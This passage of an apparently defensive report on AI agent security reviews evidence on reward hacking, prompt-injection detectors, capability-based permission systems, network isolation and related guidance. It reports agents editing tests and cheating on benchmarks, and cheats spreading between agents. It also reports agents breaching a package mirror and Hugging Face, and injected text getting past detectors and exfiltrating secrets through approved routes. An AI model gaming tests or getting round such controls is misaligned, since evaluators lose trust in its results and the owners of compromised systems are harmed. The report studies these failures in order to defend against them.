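| Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, because its own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points, although nearly two thirds of its passes had come from retrieved fixes. Apparently, it could solve many of those tasks without looking up the fix, or it remembered the fix from training, which a restricted network cannot prevent.

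Cursor calls its network filter a best-effort control. OpenAI's package mirror was meant to limit access in much the same way, but OpenAI's agents got through it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup, with no network access and no version history from after the bug report.

Separating the agent from the grader protects against tampering. In NIST's logs, five models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified. o4-mini did so most often, in eight cases. None of these attempts worked, because the scoring program restored the original test files before grading. Restoring the files didn't prevent o4-mini's five dishonest passes, in which it changed the project's code rather than the tests. Separation also doesn't protect a judge model, which has to read the submission wherever it runs.

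Auditing passing attempts can catch cheating that the grader missed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheated passes remain in those results. It also uses a language model to search for cheating on a larger scale, but warns that this will miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but not of others that an agent might find.

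Auditing failures is also useful, since a flawed test may have rejected good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks by whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault. It includes no passes, so it cannot estimate how many passes were undeserved.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest prompt reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts. Eight of the 22 models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Agents also moved from searching the web towards probing the test's own systems, which could do more damage.

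Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that saw an empty record. Developers who let agents share their work would therefore need to remove rejected cheats from the record as well as mark them wrong.

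Correcting the rewards during training is the remedy with the least public evidence. OpenAI plans to add reward models that penalise cheating and other misaligned behaviour, and to set thresholds for intervening during a training run, but it has not published results for these changes. The new reward models will also be graders, so the model in training could learn to score well with them without becoming more honest.

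## Safeguards that apply to several kinds of input

Checking image hashes, pinning package versions and using model file formats that hold only numbers each work on one kind of input. Other safeguards work on almost any input. Developers can try to recognise harmful text before a model reads it, limit what the model can do after reading it, or limit how far an intruder gets if both of those fail.

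Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard meant to stop it, of which 382 were untested. In the other 278, the protection was strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. More than half of the proposed safeguards are meant to keep harmful material out, while only 10.6% limit the damage once it is in.

### Recognising injected text

An injection detector is usually a small model that reads text before the agent does and scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the software withholds the text or stops the task. Developers can add a detector without changing the agent, which makes it the easiest of these safeguards to adopt.

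Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a test from web pages that a browser agent had read in normal use between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injected text, rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy, and paired each page with a copy without the injection. Of the 38,675 pairs, 32,187 contain injections found on real websites. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of the pairs, then tested it and 16 general models on others. The table gives results for pages in HTML. The middle column is calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates in the paper.

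| Detector | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |

Because most text is harmless, even a false-alarm rate of 1.4% can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection. Out of 100,000 pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch 98 of the 100 injected ones and flag about 1,350 clean ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be real. On GitHub, where Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in every 3.3 million items, the same rate would produce roughly 45,000 false alarms for each real attack.

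False alarms also add up within a task. If a detector flags a fraction f of harmless texts and an agent reads n of them, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task is

P(interrupted) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

This assumes that the errors are independent. With f at 1% and 50 texts, the chance is about 40%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the records and confirmations that an agent's tools return. The best detectors flagged almost no harmless outputs, but one flagged a message that said only that a password had been updated. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

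Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless outputs. At that setting, the detectors caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo. A good score on one benchmark was a poor guide to performance on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% in AgentDojo, probably because its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The detector that did best on both of Liu's agent benchmarks had trained on material that looked like tool output. A developer who picks a detector by its published score assumes that the benchmark resembles what the agent will read. The evidence against that assumption is "shown only in the laboratory".

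Some prompt-injection detectors examine the agent's internal activity instead of the text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that these detectors can pass standard tests by tracking how far a conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. Relying on these cues causes false alarms.

An agent's own model is not a reliable detector either. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on pages containing injections and, separately, classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it labelled that page an attack when asked.

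All these figures come from fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 64 times, using feedback from each failure. The target was an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard.

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
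| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the original injected pages, so it is useful against people who reuse known text, but it only slows down someone who can keep trying. Attackers can often practise in private, much as Khan tested Cline's workflow on his own copy of the repository.

### Keeping permission outside the model's context

A detector has to judge what a text means. The alternative is to let the model read anything but have ordinary software decide which of its requests to carry out. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, a system of this kind for coding agents. It gives agents specific permissions, called capabilities, such as "write to files in this folder".

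Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. That agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands parts of it to three others: a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code, and a verifier that reruns the tests. CapScope handles the job in four steps.

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the job will need.
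2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed list of capabilities, the ceiling for the whole job. The list is stored outside the model's context, so nothing an agent reads later can add to it.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a task, it asks for capabilities on the other agent's behalf. CapScope grants only those that fall within the ceiling. The runner might get permission to read and run tests but not to edit code.
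4. Each time an agent tries to use a tool, CapScope checks that agent's own list and refuses anything the list does not cover.

More formally, a capability is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the details, such as the file's location. If Σ is an agent's list, CapScope allows a request of type e with details a only if

there is some (e, φ) in Σ for which φ(a) is true

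This rule does not depend on the text that prompted the request. If a test's output contains an instruction to change the source code, the runner might try to follow it, but its list of capabilities does not include write access.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They placed an instruction for an unwanted action in one of five places, such as a README or the test output, and ran each combination three times under four arrangements.

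| Arrangement | Unwanted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions per job | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the unwanted actions were ordinary, such as writing to a project file. One set of permissions for the whole job did better, but it had to let every agent edit code because the patcher needed to.

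CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted arrangement. Of its seven failures, two happened because the first step had left out a necessary permission. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The last three had working code but ran out of time. Agents spent part of the extra time repeating requests that CapScope had denied.

The three successful attacks all came through AGENTS.md, the project instruction file. Bouras and colleagues explain that an agent can receive broader permissions than its task needs, or that injected text can influence how the orchestrator describes a task and therefore which permissions it requests. The experiment used one model and small projects, and the attacks were not designed to get around CapScope, so it is unknown how well CapScope would work against a determined attacker.

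CapScope also has to trust the file names it reads in the first step, the commands it permits and its own code. A permitted test command can run any code in the project, so the agent still needs a sandbox. Errors in the software around a model are common. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 446 published advisories about flaws in the source code of one agent, OpenClaw.

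CaMeL, an earlier design that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) discusses as related work, is stricter than CapScope. Under CapScope, injected text can still change what an agent tries to do, and an agent allowed to read a secret and write a file can copy the secret into the file. CaMeL is meant to prevent both. It separates the part of the agent that plans from the part that handles outside data, so that outside data cannot direct the plan, and it attaches permissions to individual pieces of data to limit their use. The drawback is that an agent sometimes needs directions from outside material, such as the setup steps in a project's README.

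*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tries to allow for this. After each tool output, a small trained model picks out the parts that the task needs and adds them to the material the agent may rely on. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this reduced the attack success rate from 50.2% to 3.6% on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require following harmless instructions from outside. The rate rose to between 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacks targeted the defence. Like a detector, ATrust depends on a model's judgement of the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to write text that the model misjudges.

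### Separating credentials, stores and networks

Suppose an attacker has taken over one job in a pipeline. To see how far the attacker can go, a developer can draw an arrow from job A to job B if A holds a credential that B accepts, or if A can write something that B will later read. The developer can then follow the arrows from the compromised job to find every other job the attacker could potentially reach.

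At Cline, the bug-report workflow could affect the nightly publishing job, and the nightly token could be used to publish production releases. Removing either connection would have protected production releases. In March 2026, LiteLLM's scanner ran in the same environment that held its publishing passwords, so a single connection was enough to expose them.

These examples come from incidents, so they show what shared access made possible but not how often separation stops an attacker. Separate credentials also do not help if an attacker controls the job that is supposed to publish, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Somebody also has to issue and store the credentials, and Dehghantanha counts secret storage, credential issuance and the sandbox itself among the components that an agent system has to trust.

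Network limits often fail where developers make an exception. Singh and Srinivasa tested an agent in a sandbox with no network access. No attack in their experiments caused harm there, but in the larger experiment the agent completed only 12 of 24 runs of harmless tasks, because the other 12 required an upload. They then let a service outside the sandbox send the agent's requests to an approved address. The uploads worked again, but injected instructions could now make the agent send secrets to the same address.

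The service checked where a request was going but not what it contained. Adding a check for known secrets kept all the harmless uploads working, but two attacks in the larger experiment still got through. In a separate test, the service accepted only one exact form of report, which stopped both attacks but rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. Allowing for formatting differences fixed that, but the final version was run only four times. The experiments used a single model, so the exact rates matter less than the fault, which resembles the one in OpenAI's package mirror.

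The benefit of OpenAI's two new sets of network controls depends on whether they fail independently. If each had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, both would fail 0.25% of the time. If both used the same product or accepted the same administrator's login, one flaw could defeat both, and the chance of both failing would be close to 5%.

### What guidance and company commitments cover

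In May 2025, the NSA and its partners issued guidance on AI data security for defence companies, operators of national security systems, federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three areas of risk as the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives). The recommended measures include digital signatures, records of where data came from and trusted computing infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

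The guidance therefore covers web-scale datasets, purchased data and user feedback fairly directly. Software packages, bug reports read by agents, editor extensions and evaluation sandboxes fall outside its three areas. Signatures and records of origin would help with some of these, but a bug report from a genuine user can still contain an injected instruction.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, is a profile that extends NIST's general framework for secure software development. NIST intends it for organisations that make models, build systems from them or buy those systems, and says to use it together with the general framework. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model belongs to more than one of these groups, so it has to secure its own work and also ask its suppliers how they secured theirs.

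Developers' own safety frameworks have concentrated on the theft of model weights rather than on malicious inputs. Theft is the main concern of the security commitments in the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The two problems overlap, since a malicious package could be one way to steal weights. But a company could keep its weights safe from theft and still have trained them on poisoned data.

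OpenAI's commitments after the Hugging Face intrusion are more specific about what untrusted code can reach, but they apply to high-risk runs, not to an employee who installs a package or opens a stranger's project with a coding assistant.

### The cost in speed and usefulness

The main objection to strict separation is that it slows research and makes agents less useful. Several tests have measured how it affects task completion. The table includes Progent, a system that checks every tool call against written rules. According to Singh and Srinivasa, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

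| Safeguard | Test | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Web tasks | 97.9% | 91.2% |
| CapScope | Python repairs, under attack | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, original evaluation | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, tested by Zhang and Lu | 70.9% | 33.9% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, tested by Zhang and Lu | 53.3% | 0% |
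| ATrust | AgentDyn | 53.3% | 63.3% |

In most of these tests, the safeguard lowered performance by three to seven percentage points. CaMeL's results vary far more. Zhang and Lu were testing a competitor to their own system, and their AgentDojo figures differ so much from those in the original evaluation that the choice of model or setup must matter a lot. The zero on AgentDyn is easier to explain, because an agent that cannot take directions from outside material will fail tasks that depend on them. ATrust's apparent gain is six tasks out of 60 and may be partly luck.

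Safeguards can also slow work down. CapScope more than doubled the average time for a repair, while ATrust increased the number of tokens processed by 9% to 16%. In daily use, people would also spend time approving requests that the software had refused, but Bouras and colleagues turned approval off for their experiment. None of these tests measured how much a research team slows down when its members have to request access, wait for packages or work without the internet. Failures also cause delays. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

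The objection is strongest for exploratory work, where nobody can say in advance which files or websites an agent will need. It is much weaker for publishing a package, labelling bug reports or grading a test, because those jobs need the same few permissions every time.

Developers can also check whether a permission is needed. *Aletheia* (2026) removes one of the permissions that a project's rules request for coding agents and checks whether the resulting software still passes its functional tests. If it does, the agent probably did not need that permission for the task. The same method could work for the credentials in a build job, since the person who added them may have left the company.
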